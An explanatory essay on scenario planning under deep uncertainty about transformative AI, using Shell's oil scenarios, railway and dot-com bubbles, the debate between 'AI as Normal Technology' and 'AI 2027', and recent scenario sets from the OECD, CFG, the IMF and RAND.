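# Planning for both the success and the failure of transformative AI

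## Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

Transformative AI is AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution, for example by doubling the rate of technological progress. Nobody knows whether it will arrive within a few years, within decades or at all, but governments, companies and individuals must already make long-term decisions that depend on the answer. Planning for both its success and its failure means making those decisions with at least two scenarios in mind. In a boom scenario, AI becomes transformative soon and the money invested in it pays off. In a bust scenario, AI stays well short of transformative for the whole planning period and investors write off much of what they spent.

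The threshold for "transformative" is vague. The industrial revolution took generations and has no agreed start or end date. There is also no agreed measure of the rate of technological progress, so two observers of the same economy in 2035 could disagree about whether the rate had doubled.

### A power grid for data centres

In a hypothetical example with invented figures, an energy ministry has to decide this year how much power supply to build for the data centres of 2035. They will need 20 gigawatts if AI booms, roughly the output of twenty large nuclear reactors, but only 2 gigawatts if it busts. The ministry's analysts put the chance of a boom at 40% and a bust at 60%.

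If the minister wants one number, the analysts can give the most likely outcome, 2 gigawatts, or the average, 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 20 = 9.2 gigawatts. Building for 2 gigawatts leaves the country 18 short in a boom, to which the analysts themselves gave a 40% chance. Building for 9.2, a level of demand that none of them expects, leaves 7.2 gigawatts idle after a bust or 10.8 too few in a boom. A third plan is to build for 2, secure the land and permits for 20, and order the rest when demand appears. That plan may turn out too slow or too expensive, but a minister who is given only one number is unlikely to consider it.

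Wack (1985) argued in *Scenarios* that forecasts are accurate more often than not, because tomorrow usually resembles today, but that they fail at turning points, just when whole strategies become obsolete. A boom or a bust in AI would be such a turning point. Wack reproduced one major oil company's 1978 forecast of world oil demand. The company spent more than most on studying its business environment and gave a range, but by 1984 actual demand was far outside it. He also cited five prominent economic forecasters whose median prediction in the summer of 1981 was that the US economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982. It shrank by 1.8%. He picked these cases to make his point, so they do not show how often forecasts fail.

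### The basic terms

The examples in this table come from one imaginary forecaster.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | A claim about what will happen or how probable it is, which one can score against the outcome | "There is a 30% chance that AI companies' combined revenue will fall in 2028." |
| Point forecast | A forecast reduced to one value | "Transformative AI will arrive in 2032." |
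| Probability distribution | Probabilities for all the possible outcomes, adding up to 100% | "10% by the end of 2030, 35% in 2031–2040, 35% in 2041–2100, 20% later or never." |
| Mode | The single most probable value | "2032 is the likeliest year, with a 5% chance." |
| Median | The value with half of the probability on either side | "It is as likely to come by 2043 as after it." |
| Calibration | The match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Of 50 AI developments to which she gave 70%, 35 happened. |
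| Scenario | An internally consistent account of how the future could unfold, which need not be the most likely one | Investors stop funding new data centres in 2028, two large developers merge, and existing models settle into office software. |

The forecaster's mode and median are eleven years apart, although both summarise the same beliefs. If she tells a journalist "2032", she is honestly reporting her mode, but the journalist may well not realise that she sees at least an 80% chance that the event will happen later or never. Distributions over dates are often skewed this way because an event can come only a little sooner than expected but much later.

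Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many forecasts. Transformative AI will arrive once or not at all, so evaluators can check calibration only on smaller questions that come up often. A scenario cannot be scored this way, because its writer has not claimed that it will happen.

### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

The economist Frank Knight separated two situations that ordinary speech runs together. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, kept the word "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and the word "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. The owner of a data centre with 100,000 chips can look up how many failed in past years and budget for replacements, and in Knight's terms she faces a risk. There is no comparable record of economies that have been through an AI boom or bust. The ministry's analysts could still put 40% on a boom, but the figure expresses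 their judgment and has no count of past cases behind it. (Planners disagree about whether scenarios should carry such figures at all.)

A more detailed definition comes from RAND, an American research institute. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, speak of deep uncertainty where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, one or more of the following:

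- The model, meaning how the main driving forces relate to one another. For AI, one such question is whether ever more computing power will keep producing more capable systems.
- The probability distributions for the important variables in the model, such as the price of computing in 2035.
- How to value the outcomes. A minister who fears blackouts and a minister who fears paying for idle power stations can accept the same forecast and still want different grids.

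This definition goes beyond Knight's in two ways. Disagreement about values is enough to make a decision deeply uncertain, even among people who agree on every probability. And because the definition covers disagreement as well as ignorance, a decision remains deeply uncertain when one expert feels sure of a boom but the colleagues she must decide with feel sure of a bust. Lempert and his co-authors had horizons of 25 to 100 years in mind, but the three conditions don't depend on the length of the horizon, and the grid decision plausibly meets all of them.

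Lempert and colleagues warned that a policy optimised for a best-guess forecast may fail when a surprise comes. They criticised small sets of scenarios almost as strongly, because in their view any handful of stories about the long-term future is bound to be wrong. They therefore use computers to generate hundreds to millions of scenarios and look for plans that do reasonably well across them. Their objection applies to anyone who plans with one boom and one bust. The usual defence is the practical one that managers can't discuss a million scenarios but can discuss a few, and the history of scenario planning gives it some support.

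### From nuclear war to oil

Scenario planning began in the 1950s. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) names the French government, RAND and the US military as its first users. Herman Kahn, a physicist, was the central figure at RAND. He worked on nuclear strategy, which had almost no past cases to extrapolate from. According to *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026), Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener saw a scenario as an imagined chain of events, written to show what causes what and where someone could still decide differently. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell its methods to corporations. Shell was an early client, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history based partly on the papers of Pierre Wack, the Shell planner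 who made the method famous.

Shell at the time relied on forecasts. In 1965 it had introduced a planning system called Unified Planning Machinery, which covered six years, the first in detail and the other five in outline. According to Wack, the system assumed a world of "more of the same". Six years was too short for an oil company's projects, so Shell commissioned studies of the year 2000. In 1967 Wack and his colleague Ted Newland took part in an exercise that Kahn led at the Hudson Institute. Its two main results, according to *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2021), were a harmonious world of free trade and a "world of internal contradictions" with protectionism and heavy state control.

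Wack admitted that his early scenarios failed. For Shell's French company, he combined two obvious uncertainties, how much natural gas there would be and whether France would open up its oil market, into four scenarios that didn't help anyone make decisions. A set of four for Shell's top management in 1971 also failed to help. He called such sets "first-generation" scenarios. They put numbers on an uncertainty that is already obvious, for instance that oil may cost $20 or $40 a barrel. A pair of AI scenarios that amounts to "the investment pays off, or it does not" would be first-generation.

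For the next round, his team studied what each party would want. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within years, so Iran would come to prefer high prices to high output. Saudi Arabia had the oil but could not usefully spend the revenue, so it had reason to leave the oil in the ground. No producer had both ample reserves and a strong need for money, while the importing countries were counting on ever larger supplies. The planners concluded that a disruption was coming and that only its date and size were uncertain.

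Shell's planners presented two families of scenarios in September 1972. In the A family, oil supply broke down around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. In the B family, there was enough oil. The B scenarios were meant to show managers what would have to happen for their optimism to be justified. One of them, nicknamed the "three miracles", required huge new discoveries in every oil region at once, producers willing to deplete their reserves for their customers' benefit, and no war or accident, since there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of the necessary discoveries. If there were three regions with independent chances, the probability of success in all of them would be 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

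Managers were impressed, but by Wack's estimate no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on what they had heard. The team tried again in 1973 and added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. The planners used these to measure regret, meaning how much worse Shell would do by preparing for a shock that came late than by following the best plan for that future. The oil embargo began that October, about two years earlier than the planners had expected, and prices quadrupled.

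### What Shell gained

The popular version of this story, in which Shell foresaw the oil shock and profited, rests largely on the accounts of people who took part. One of them, Jefferson (2022), who became Shell's chief economist in January 1974, gives a different account in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. He points out that even the "Energy Crisis" scenario of January 1973 had oil rising only to $6.15 a barrel. His own guess had been $10 to $12, and he recalls that it proved right. He also blames the early scenario work for encouraging Shell to make a costly move into nuclear power. In 1973 the company bought half of a reactor business, which it gave up in 1981. He thinks Wack and Newland then underrated the danger of upheaval in the Middle East in the late 1970s and prepared too late for the fall in oil prices that followed.

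The historian Bretton Fosbrook doubts that the scenarios changed Shell's operating strategy much and sees them more as a product of business-school teaching. Turnbull welcomes that scepticism but reports that Wack's papers show the scenarios did influence the company. He adds that other oil companies also warned governments of shortages. Andersson writes of a "mythologization" of the method and argues that Shell used scenarios to persuade governments and the public as well as to plan.

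Defenders can fairly reply that missing a price by half, as with the $6.15 figure, is no failure, since Shell-style scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future", according to an article in the Harvard Business Review (2013). By the same reasoning, the embargo is not evidence for the method. A better test is whether the scenarios changed Shell's decisions, and Jefferson, though a critic, offers some of the best evidence that they did. In his experience, they mainly cooled unfounded enthusiasm for heavy investment. In 1981, for example, he used one named "Hard Times" to talk Shell's European refining business out of an expansion. Nobody can say what the practice was worth in money, because there is no identical company that went without scenarios to compare with Shell.

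### The standard procedure

Practitioners vary the details, but the work usually goes in this order. The grid decision serves as the example throughout.

1. *The decision.* Planners fix what they have to decide and by when: how many gigawatts to order this year, say, and not "the future of AI". Wack put the scenarios that Shell's managers later ignored down to one cause, that the planners had not addressed what worried those managers most.

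2. *The driving forces.* They list what could move the outcome and set aside whatever they control themselves. For the grid, the list might include what customers will pay for AI, how much electricity a given task needs, and local opposition to new sites. As with Iran and Saudi Arabia, it helps to ask what each party wants.

3. *What is already determined.* Some future events follow from things that have happened. Wack compared them to monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, after which anyone can predict the flood at Rishikesh within two days and at Benares some days later. For the ministry they include the data centres that are nearly complete and the abilities that existing AI models already have, which a bust would not erase.

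4. *The main uncertainties.* Of the forces that remain, planners often pick the two most uncertain and combine them into four themes. The ministry might pick the pace of AI progress and the electricity needed per task. The combination shows something that "boom or bust" hides, namely that a boom with very efficient chips could need far less than 20 gigawatts.

5. *The narratives.* A workshop typically writes three to five, each a causal story that leads from the present to its end state. Abdelwahed and colleagues list the usual criteria: a scenario should be plausible (which does not mean likely), internally consistent, relevant to the decision and a challenge to what the organisation expects, and the scenarios should differ in structure. More is not better. Wack came to think that the six of 1972 had been far too many, and he opened the second of his two 1985 articles, *Shooting the Rapids*,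 with a futurist whose own set of six he had found impenetrable.

6. *The test of plans.* Planners take each candidate plan through each scenario and record how it fares. How to choose among the plans afterwards is a question for decision rules. The test can also turn up new plans, like the one with the land and permits, and Wack thought this mattered more in the long run than guarding against risk, in a passage that the consultancy Rohrbeck Heger quotes in *Using Scenarios as a Strategic Tool* (2019). Many organisations never get this far. Chermack and colleagues summarise a study of 24 large Australian companies that published climate scenarios, of which only some had changed their investments, business models or risk management in any concrete way.

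7. *The signposts.* Last, planners name in advance the observations that would be more probable under one scenario than under another, and decide who will watch for them. If developers began to cancel their applications for grid connections, for example, the ministry would have reason to shift some belief towards a bust. A signpost has to appear early enough to act on, so the ministry should work backwards from the last date on which it could still order the equipment for a larger grid.

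## What success and failure of transformative AI can mean

The boom and bust scenarios each specify both whether AI becomes transformative and whether its investors profit, but not whether people end up better off. These outcomes don't always occur together, so someone who warns that AI will fail may mean that the technology will stop improving, that the companies building it will go bankrupt, or that it will work and do great harm. Each of these failures requires different preparations. For example, the bankruptcies could ruin a pension fund even in a decade when the technology did very well.

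### Three questions

Whether AI counts as transformative depends on when we ask, because it could fall short in 2035 and still get there by 2070. It also matters how long the effect lasts. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) contrasts inventions like the light bulb, which raised output per hour once and then stopped adding to growth, with inventions like the dynamo and the microscope, whose effects on growth lasted longer. The two kinds can look alike for years. In *From AI boom to economic bust*, published in The Korea Times, an Oxford researcher supposes that AI doubles productivity in manufacturing, law and banking, which together make up about 20% of the US economy, so total output rises by 20%. If that took ten years, it would add about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth of roughly 2%. Growth would nearly double for a decade and then fall back, but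 an observer in the fifth year could easily mistake the increase for a permanent one.

Investors get their money back only if the builders of AI keep enough of the value it creates. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovating companies in the US kept 3.7% of the value of their new ideas between 1948 and 2001. *Are bubbles good, actually?* (Harford, 2025) points out that a similar split for AI could benefit society and still be catastrophic for investors. As a hypothetical example, suppose companies spend $3 trillion and AI creates $20 trillion of value. They would need to keep 15% of that value to break even, and if they kept 3.7%, they would get back $740 billion and lose about three quarters of their money. AI companies may well keep more than the average innovator, especially if one of them gets far ahead. But a strategist interviewed by Fortune (2026) expects even the chipmakers'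 "astronomical margins" to collapse once supply catches up with demand, because the companies have nothing that keeps competitors out.

A transformative technology can be good for some people and bad for others, and its effect on the same people can change over twenty years. The industrial revolution was as transformative as any technological change. It increased demand for weavers at first and raised their wages, according to the IMF (2025). Then machines took over weaving, and hand-loom weavers ended up working 18 hours a day for collapsing pay. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, Nolan argues that it hardly matters to most people which AI company makes how much money, and that they should care about what AI does to work and to the distribution of power.

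### The eight combinations

Three yes-or-no questions allow eight combinations. All the answers in the table refer to the same planning period, say up to 2035.

| Transformative? | Profit for investors? | Good for people? | A plausible story | Is it coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | AI takes over most scientific research. Its owners profit, and cheap medicine and higher tax revenue spread the gains. | Yes. Promoters of AI usually describe this one. |
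| Yes | Yes | No | AI takes over most jobs. Its owners collect the income, and everyone else loses wages and political influence. | Yes, but "profit" means nothing if the harm is human extinction. |
| Yes | No | Yes | Rival companies and free models push prices down to cost, and users get nearly all the benefit. | Yes, if someone keeps paying for research after the losses. |
| Yes | No | No | The leading companies go bankrupt. A government takes over their systems and uses them for surveillance and war. | Yes. |
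| No | Yes | Yes | AI becomes ordinary office software, and customers pay enough for it to cover the data centres. | Only if spending stays in proportion to what customers will pay. |
| No | Yes | No | Companies earn well from AI that monitors workers and manipulates customers, with little gain in output. | The same limit on spending applies. |
| No | No | Yes | Progress stalls and shares collapse. Businesses and scientists go on using the existing models cheaply. | Yes, if the crash does not cause a long recession. |
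| No | No | No | Progress stalls. The crash hits pensions and jobs, and firms use the AI they have to cut staff. | Yes. The Korea Times piece comes close to it. |

The boom scenario covers the top two rows and the bust scenario the bottom two. Half of the table belongs to neither.

The two rows in which investors profit from AI that never becomes transformative look the least plausible, given how much companies are spending. The Korea Times piece puts the AI build-out at $2.4 trillion. To return 10% a year, it would have to bring in $240 billion annually on top of the cost of replacing old chips. That is a huge sum for a young industry but less than 1% of a US economy of about $30 trillion. AI could therefore earn it without anything like an industrial revolution, though this becomes less plausible as spending grows.

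Some people would rule out most of the top half for another reason. *The future will be weirder than that*, an essay addressed to animal-welfare advocates, argues that only two futures are plausible. Either AI progress slows down, or superintelligent AI makes the world so strange that today's institutions no longer exist. Asking whether shareholders made a profit would then make as little sense as asking whether medieval guilds did well out of the railways. This conclusion assumes that AI will pass quickly through the stage at which it resembles earlier industrial revolutions, which people who expect slow change dispute.

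### The British railway mania

In the 1840s, British investors lost heavily on railways, a technology that worked. Parliament authorised 4,538 miles of new line in 1846. According to *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), railway spending peaked the next year at about £44 million, when the national government budget was about £50 million. The best-known index of railway shares fell by 64% between the summer of 1845 and the end of 1849. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares originally priced at £50 that rose to £120 and then fell to £20.

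*The Railway Mania* (Odlyzko, 2012) attributes the losses mainly to building too much, with higher costs and lower revenues than the promoters had promised, whereas popular accounts put much of the blame on fraud. The per-mile figures below are Odlyzko's, and the totals are those figures multiplied by the mileage.

| | 1844 | 1850 |
|---|---|---|
| Miles in service | 2,240 | 6,621 |
| Construction cost per mile | £35,700 | £35,200 |
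| Annual revenue per mile | £3,280 | £2,080 |
| Total construction cost | £80 million | £233 million |
| Total annual revenue | £7.3 million | £13.8 million |

Investors had put in about £153 million more, and the railways took in £6.4 million more a year, or 4% of the extra capital, before paying for staff and coal. Promoters had typically promised 10%, or £2,000 of revenue a year per mile on lines costing £20,000 a mile. Investors did not lose the whole £153 million, since most of the lines went on earning something.

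Meanwhile, the country had three times as much railway. Companies were still building even in 1850, because they had already spent so much that a small return on a finished line was better than none. In 1855 *The Economist* called the railways an honour to the age mechanically but "great failures" commercially.

This is why some investors welcome bubbles. "I think it is a bubble, but bubbles are good for innovation," the venture capitalist Steve Jang said of AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. But the historian William Quinn told Harford that the railway bubble gave Britain a badly designed network that still causes problems, whereas much of Europe planned its railways centrally. The economic historian Mark Casson designed an alternative British network for 1914 and found that 13,000 miles of track would have served the same purpose as the 20,000 that existed, according to Odlyzko (2016). The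 great value of the railways to Britain therefore doesn't show that the mania was valuable.

Share prices also collapsed in an earlier railway mania, in the 1830s, and in 1837 the pessimists seemed to be right. But the lines opened and attracted traffic, and within a few years investors who held on had done well. Odlyzko thinks this success encouraged the delusions of the next decade. It also means that a fall in share prices is weak evidence about whether investors will eventually profit.

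### The dot-com and telecom crash

Share prices fell even faster after 2000. Nortel, which made network equipment, was worth $230 billion in the summer of 2000 and had lost more than 90% of its value a year later, according to Prof G Media. That loss was over $200 billion, though much of it was wealth that had existed only in the share price. Odlyzko names the long-distance fibre networks in the US and the auctions of 3G mobile spectrum in Europe as the two largest disasters in actual spending. Each cost on the order of $100 billion. The auction money went to governments, so taxpayers gained from the telecom investors' losses there.

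The fibre stayed in the ground, the spectrum could still carry calls and data, and Amazon survived. Some of the technology of companies whose shareholders had lost nearly everything also survived. The advertising company DoubleClick fell from a valuation of $12 billion to $800 million, a 93% loss for anyone who invested at the top and sold at the bottom. Google bought it in 2007 for $3 billion, so a buyer who had acquired the whole company at the bottom could have nearly quadrupled their money.

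The internet went on to reach almost every office, but *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, describes its effect on productivity as small. If he is right, the internet was not transformative in the sense used here, and the dot-com crash belongs in the row where the technology falls short, investors lose and people still benefit. The railways were part of the industrial revolution, so their crash fits better in the row where the technology is transformative and investors lose. The two crashes support quite different expectations about what comes after an AI crash, although they are often cited together as proof that bubbles end well.

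### Where the analogy is weak

AI chips become outdated much faster than railway track or optical fibre. Trains still use routes that Victorian investors paid for, and fibre laid in 2000 could sit unused for years and still be useful when customers arrived. Data centre owners expect chips to be useful for years rather than decades, because newer chips do more work for the same electricity. If demand took a decade to recover after an AI crash, most of the chips bought before it would be obsolete. The buildings, power lines and grid connections would last longer, as would the trained models, which are files that anyone who has them can copy. Even so, less of what investors had paid for would remain useful than after the railway crash around 1850.

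Railway investors also faced fewer unknowns. They knew what a train did, but misjudged how many paying passengers and how much freight there would be. With AI, we don't yet know what the technology will be able to do. Odlyzko, who has studied the railway manias in more detail than almost anyone, told Harford that he was unimpressed by the comparison between railways and AI for this reason.

AI is also funded differently from Britain's railways, which individuals paid for almost entirely with their own money. Quinn observes that a bursting bubble does limited damage when banks are not involved. AI companies, however, borrow, and according to a market report quoted by the technology blog dshr (2026), AI accounts for nearly half of all new investment-grade bonds, the relatively safe kind that pension funds and insurers hold. An AI crash could therefore hurt many people who never chose to invest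 in AI, which makes the combinations with a harmless crash less likely.

A financial crash would also affect AI technology more than it affected railways. A half-built railway is useless, so companies had a reason to finish it. An AI company that runs short of money can cancel next year's research and keep selling the model it has. Finally, people choose these two examples because the technology succeeded. The promoters of the 1830s also offered sail-powered trains and rocket-powered locomotives, which left nothing behind.

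### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor published an essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, in April 2025. They expect AI to have effects on society comparable to those of electricity, but over decades, even if the technology keeps improving fast. They do not forecast a crash or say that AI progress will stall, though readers often mistakenly count them among the people who predict a bust.

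They divide the path from an invention to its effects into four stages, each with its own speed limit. In the case of legal work:

1. Developers build a more capable model, which may pass the bar exam.
2. Someone turns it into a product. Lawyers do not spend their days answering exam questions, and a tool that occasionally invents a court case is of little use to them, so this stage requires reliability as well as ability.
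3. Individual lawyers learn what the product is good for.
4. Law firms, courts and legislators change how they work. This was the slow part when factories switched to electricity.

The last stage can take a very long time. Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, gives the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology even though the drawbacks are obvious.

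They conclude that people shouldn't adopt their view because a new model disappoints, as many did after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. A breakthrough shouldn't count against it either. This is consistent, but it makes the view hard to test with the most common kind of AI news. The evidence would have to come from how quickly organisations change.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make AI similar to past technologies. The logic seems right. Electricity never improved its own design, so its slow spread is weak evidence about a technology that might. *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay's assumptions, also notes that before ChatGPT most people would have considered a transformation within decades quite fast.

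Slow diffusion hurts anyone who borrowed money expecting quick returns. General-purpose technologies often raise productivity more slowly than investors hope, according to *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026), a paper on India's policy options. If lenders want repayment in five years and law firms take twenty to reorganise, AI companies can go bankrupt even if everything Narayanan and Kapoor predict comes true. *The economic impact of AI* describes such a future, called "Excel in prose", in which AI automates routine writing much as spreadsheets automated arithmetic, productivity growth recovers, and many of the early companies fail.

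### AI that automates its own research

The opposing view starts from AI research, much of which is writing code and running experiments. AI systems can increasingly do this work, so better AI would speed up the research that produces the next AI, and so on. In the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario that follows this loop to superintelligence.

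The strength of the loop depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose a research project takes 100 days and AI cuts 80 of them to almost nothing. The other 20 days remain, so the project gets at most five times faster, however good AI becomes at the rest. This limit disappears if AI does all of the work. *AI 2027* accepts this reasoning and expects a dramatic acceleration only around the time of full automation.

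Narayanan and Kapoor reply that other limits would remain. They think that AI can learn many skills only through use in the real world, as self-driving cars did over decades, and that no improvement in its design can avoid this. *AI 2027* predicts that competition will push governments and companies to remove such obstacles. According to Kalish's summary in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, the US and China set up special economic zones for this purpose in the scenario. The main source of disagreement between the two sides is probably whether real-world limits will keep slowing AI down. Narayanan and Kapoor have conceded that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

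### What the two camps agree on

In July 2025, members of both camps looked for strong disagreements about the near future at a two-day workshop and found none. That November, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues published a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, with eleven points of agreement. Several concern "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do at a computer, but faster and cheaper. The table gives the main points.

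| Topic | Both camps | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | AI may beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028. | Some of these tests are good evidence that automated AI research is close. | High scores do not make real jobs easy to automate. |
| Everyday tasks | At the end of 2029, AI may still be unable to book a flight reliably. | Developers will probably fix this within ten years. | It will take much longer. |
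| Strong AGI | It will probably not arrive before 2029. If it arrives within a decade, AI will not be a normal technology. | Their median dates are 2030, 2033 and 2035. | It will not come soon, and people will outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. |
| Safety | Nobody has solved alignment, the problem of making AI behave in line with human values. Current AI should not control critical systems. | Other safeguards will fail against superhuman AI, so alignment is essential. | Other ways of controlling AI will help to manage its effects. |

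They also agreed that AI developers should report openly on safety and accept independent audits, that governments need their own experts, and that rapid improvement of AI in secret would be dangerous. This agreement is useful to a government that doesn't know which side to believe, because the two sides support these measures for different reasons. It doesn't show that either side is right about the years up to 2029. The two sides could also share a mistake, and the statement reflects what five or six people thought in late 2025.

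Lifland and colleagues promised to develop metrics for telling the two futures apart, but no second joint statement seems to have followed. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, went beyond the common ground by proposing to delay superintelligence until 2040. It would do this by slowing research, requiring more transparency and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably welcome the transparency but are less likely to support the slowdown, since they think policymakers should worry less about how fast AI develops and more about how people use it.

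### Which scenarios are rivals

Two scenarios are rivals if they can't both be true of the same period. Strong AGI by 2035 and slow, normal diffusion until 2035 are rivals, and proponents of both say so. A technical plateau that lasts until 2035 and automated research that takes off before then are also rivals. Evidence for one rival is evidence against the other, and a planner can reasonably ask which is more probable.

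A financial crash can occur alongside any of these outcomes. It can accompany a plateau, or normal diffusion if the returns come too late to repay lenders. It can also happen on the way to transformative AI, or even because of it, if competition drives the price of very capable systems towards zero. People can be harmed with or without a crash, and at any level of technology, as the weavers were.

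The rival scenarios can also happen one after another. Both camps expect AI to remain a normal technology for some years, and *AI 2027* predicts that this period will end with strong AGI. Progress could also plateau from 2028 to 2033 and then resume with a new method.

For the energy ministry choosing between 2 and 20 gigawatts, the order of events can matter more than whether the outcome is labelled a success or a failure. Suppose that AI shares crash in 2028, developers cancel their projects, and demand in 2029 matches the bust scenario. If the ministry concludes that the bust has arrived and sells its reserved land, it will have nowhere to build when demand returns in 2033. The ministry can learn a good deal about AI companies' finances from a crash, but rather little about how much electricity data centres will need in 2035.

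## Scenario sets for AI and whether to give them probabilities

An energy ministry would not have to write its own AI scenarios from nothing. Several organisations have published scenario sets, meaning groups of scenarios to consider together for one decision. Four recent ones differ a good deal in which futures they include:

- Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four paths that AI's abilities could take. They wrote it as a working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.
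- CFG's *The future of AI* (2025) contains five scenarios. CFG is the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank.
- Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026), in *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, describe two speeds at which AI could spread through the economy. Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the IMF, presented the pair in April 2026.
- Sytsma (2026), in *Infinite Potential*, reports on 26 games in which RAND asked players to respond to the disruption that artificial general intelligence (AGI) might cause. AGI here means, roughly, AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

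| Scenario set | Does AI plateau in any scenario? | Does AI become transformative in any? | Does it give probabilities? | Main advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (Hobbs and colleagues) | Yes, at about the level of late 2025 | Yes, if AI that matches or surpasses people at mental work counts | No | Consider the full range when making policy |
| CFG | Yes | Yes, up to an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself | No numbers | Test policies against all the scenarios and build resilience |
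| IMF (Barhoumi and colleagues) | No, AI reaches the level of human experts in both | Yes, if it spreads quickly | No | Prepare taxes, safety nets and financial supervision for either speed |
| RAND games (Sytsma) | No | Yes, both scenarios start from it | No, the disruption is a premise | Prepare before the crisis, because existing tools may be too slow |

A government that used only the IMF or RAND scenarios would never consider a future in which the technology itself falls short.

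### How the four sets came about

Hobbs and colleagues developed four scenarios for AI in 2030. They reviewed the research, interviewed nine AI experts and extended past trends, then received comments on the scenarios from an OECD expert group. They rate AI on nine abilities, including language, creativity and robotic intelligence, from 1 to 5, with 5 being roughly human level. If progress accelerates, AI reaches 5 by 2030 on everything except robotic intelligence and physical manipulation, where it reaches 4. If rapid progress continues without accelerating, AI can do many professional computer tasks that would take a person a month. If progress slows, AI handles well-defined tasks that take hours or days, and if it stalls, AI stays about where it was when they wrote.

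These scenarios cover only what AI can do, so a financial crash could accompany any of them. They are also based on information up to October 2025. AI has improved since then, and a stall that began now would leave it more capable than in the paper's stall scenario. The bottom of the range should therefore be higher today.

CFG worked more mechanically. CFG says its team listed 25 factors that could shape AI's future and cut them to nine yes-or-no questions, such as whether AI speeds up AI research at least threefold and whether one developer gets a year ahead of the rest. These questions allow 512 combinations of answers. The team discarded those it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant and grouped the rest, with comments from outside experts. The result was five scenarios, each with two endings.

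CFG excluded every future in which the US and China race for AI supremacy without automated AI research, because it doubted that governments would race without the rapid gains such research would bring. This rule removes 128 of the 512 combinations. CFG also excluded futures with powerful, freely downloadable models and no large-scale misuse. It said these futures were not unlikely, but left them out because misuse is more relevant to policymakers.

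CFG's "Plateau" scenario is also less of a failure for AI than its name suggests. In one ending, a last enormous training run disappoints, AI shares collapse, and people keep using existing AI. In the other, the run succeeds, and within months criminals use freely available AI agents (software that does multi-step tasks by itself) to attack companies and local governments.

The IMF scenarios come from a workshop in December 2025, where about 30 IMF staff and 15 outside experts split into six groups. Each group worked out what would happen if governments changed nothing, and then what would happen if they responded. Both scenarios use the timelines of the heads of leading AI companies, in which AI reaches the level of human experts within five years. Barhoumi and colleagues acknowledge that this is much faster than the median economic forecast assumes, but they chose it to prepare for events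 outside the normal range.

In the slower scenario, regulation and public resistance hold AI back. Returns disappoint investors in 2027, and companies that borrowed to build data centres get into financial trouble. The IMF therefore has a scenario in which the technology works but its investors lose money, but none in which AI stops improving. This affects how widely its advice applies. Barhoumi and colleagues want governments to make safety nets less dependent on employment and to improve how they tax capital income and unusually high profits as revenue from wages shrinks, though without a blunt "robot tax". A finance ministry would also want to know how these reforms perform if AI plateaus and wages hold up, which the workshop did not examine.

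RAND ran its games between April 2025 and May 2026 with people from government, business and civil society. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), a report on an earlier series with the same title, describes the format. Players receive a scenario that is both an acute crisis and a step on the way to transformative AI, and someone playing the National Security Advisor leads them through it. In the economic games, players nearly always warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers very quickly and overwhelm existing safety nets. The organisers had told them to assume AGI, so their agreement is not evidence that this will happen. The games are better suited to identifying responses that nobody has prepared.

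In other work on a milder future, RAND compared an economic scenario called "Agent World", where AI performs tasks by itself at least as well as people, with one called "Tool World", where AI only assists people.

### Judgments of likelihood in words

These sets still include judgments of likelihood, even though they avoid numbers. The experts Hobbs and colleagues interviewed mostly expected the two middle scenarios, slower or continued progress, although all of them thought a wide range was plausible. CFG calls its scenarios "not predictive", but one of its main conclusions is that non-disruptive futures are unlikely.

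The UK's Government Office for Science (GO-Science) has done something similar. Its *AI Scenarios 2030*, a set for use across the British government, includes the usual statement that its scenarios are not predictions. In the next sentence, it says it is clear that AI will have a profound impact by 2030, which is a confident forecast.

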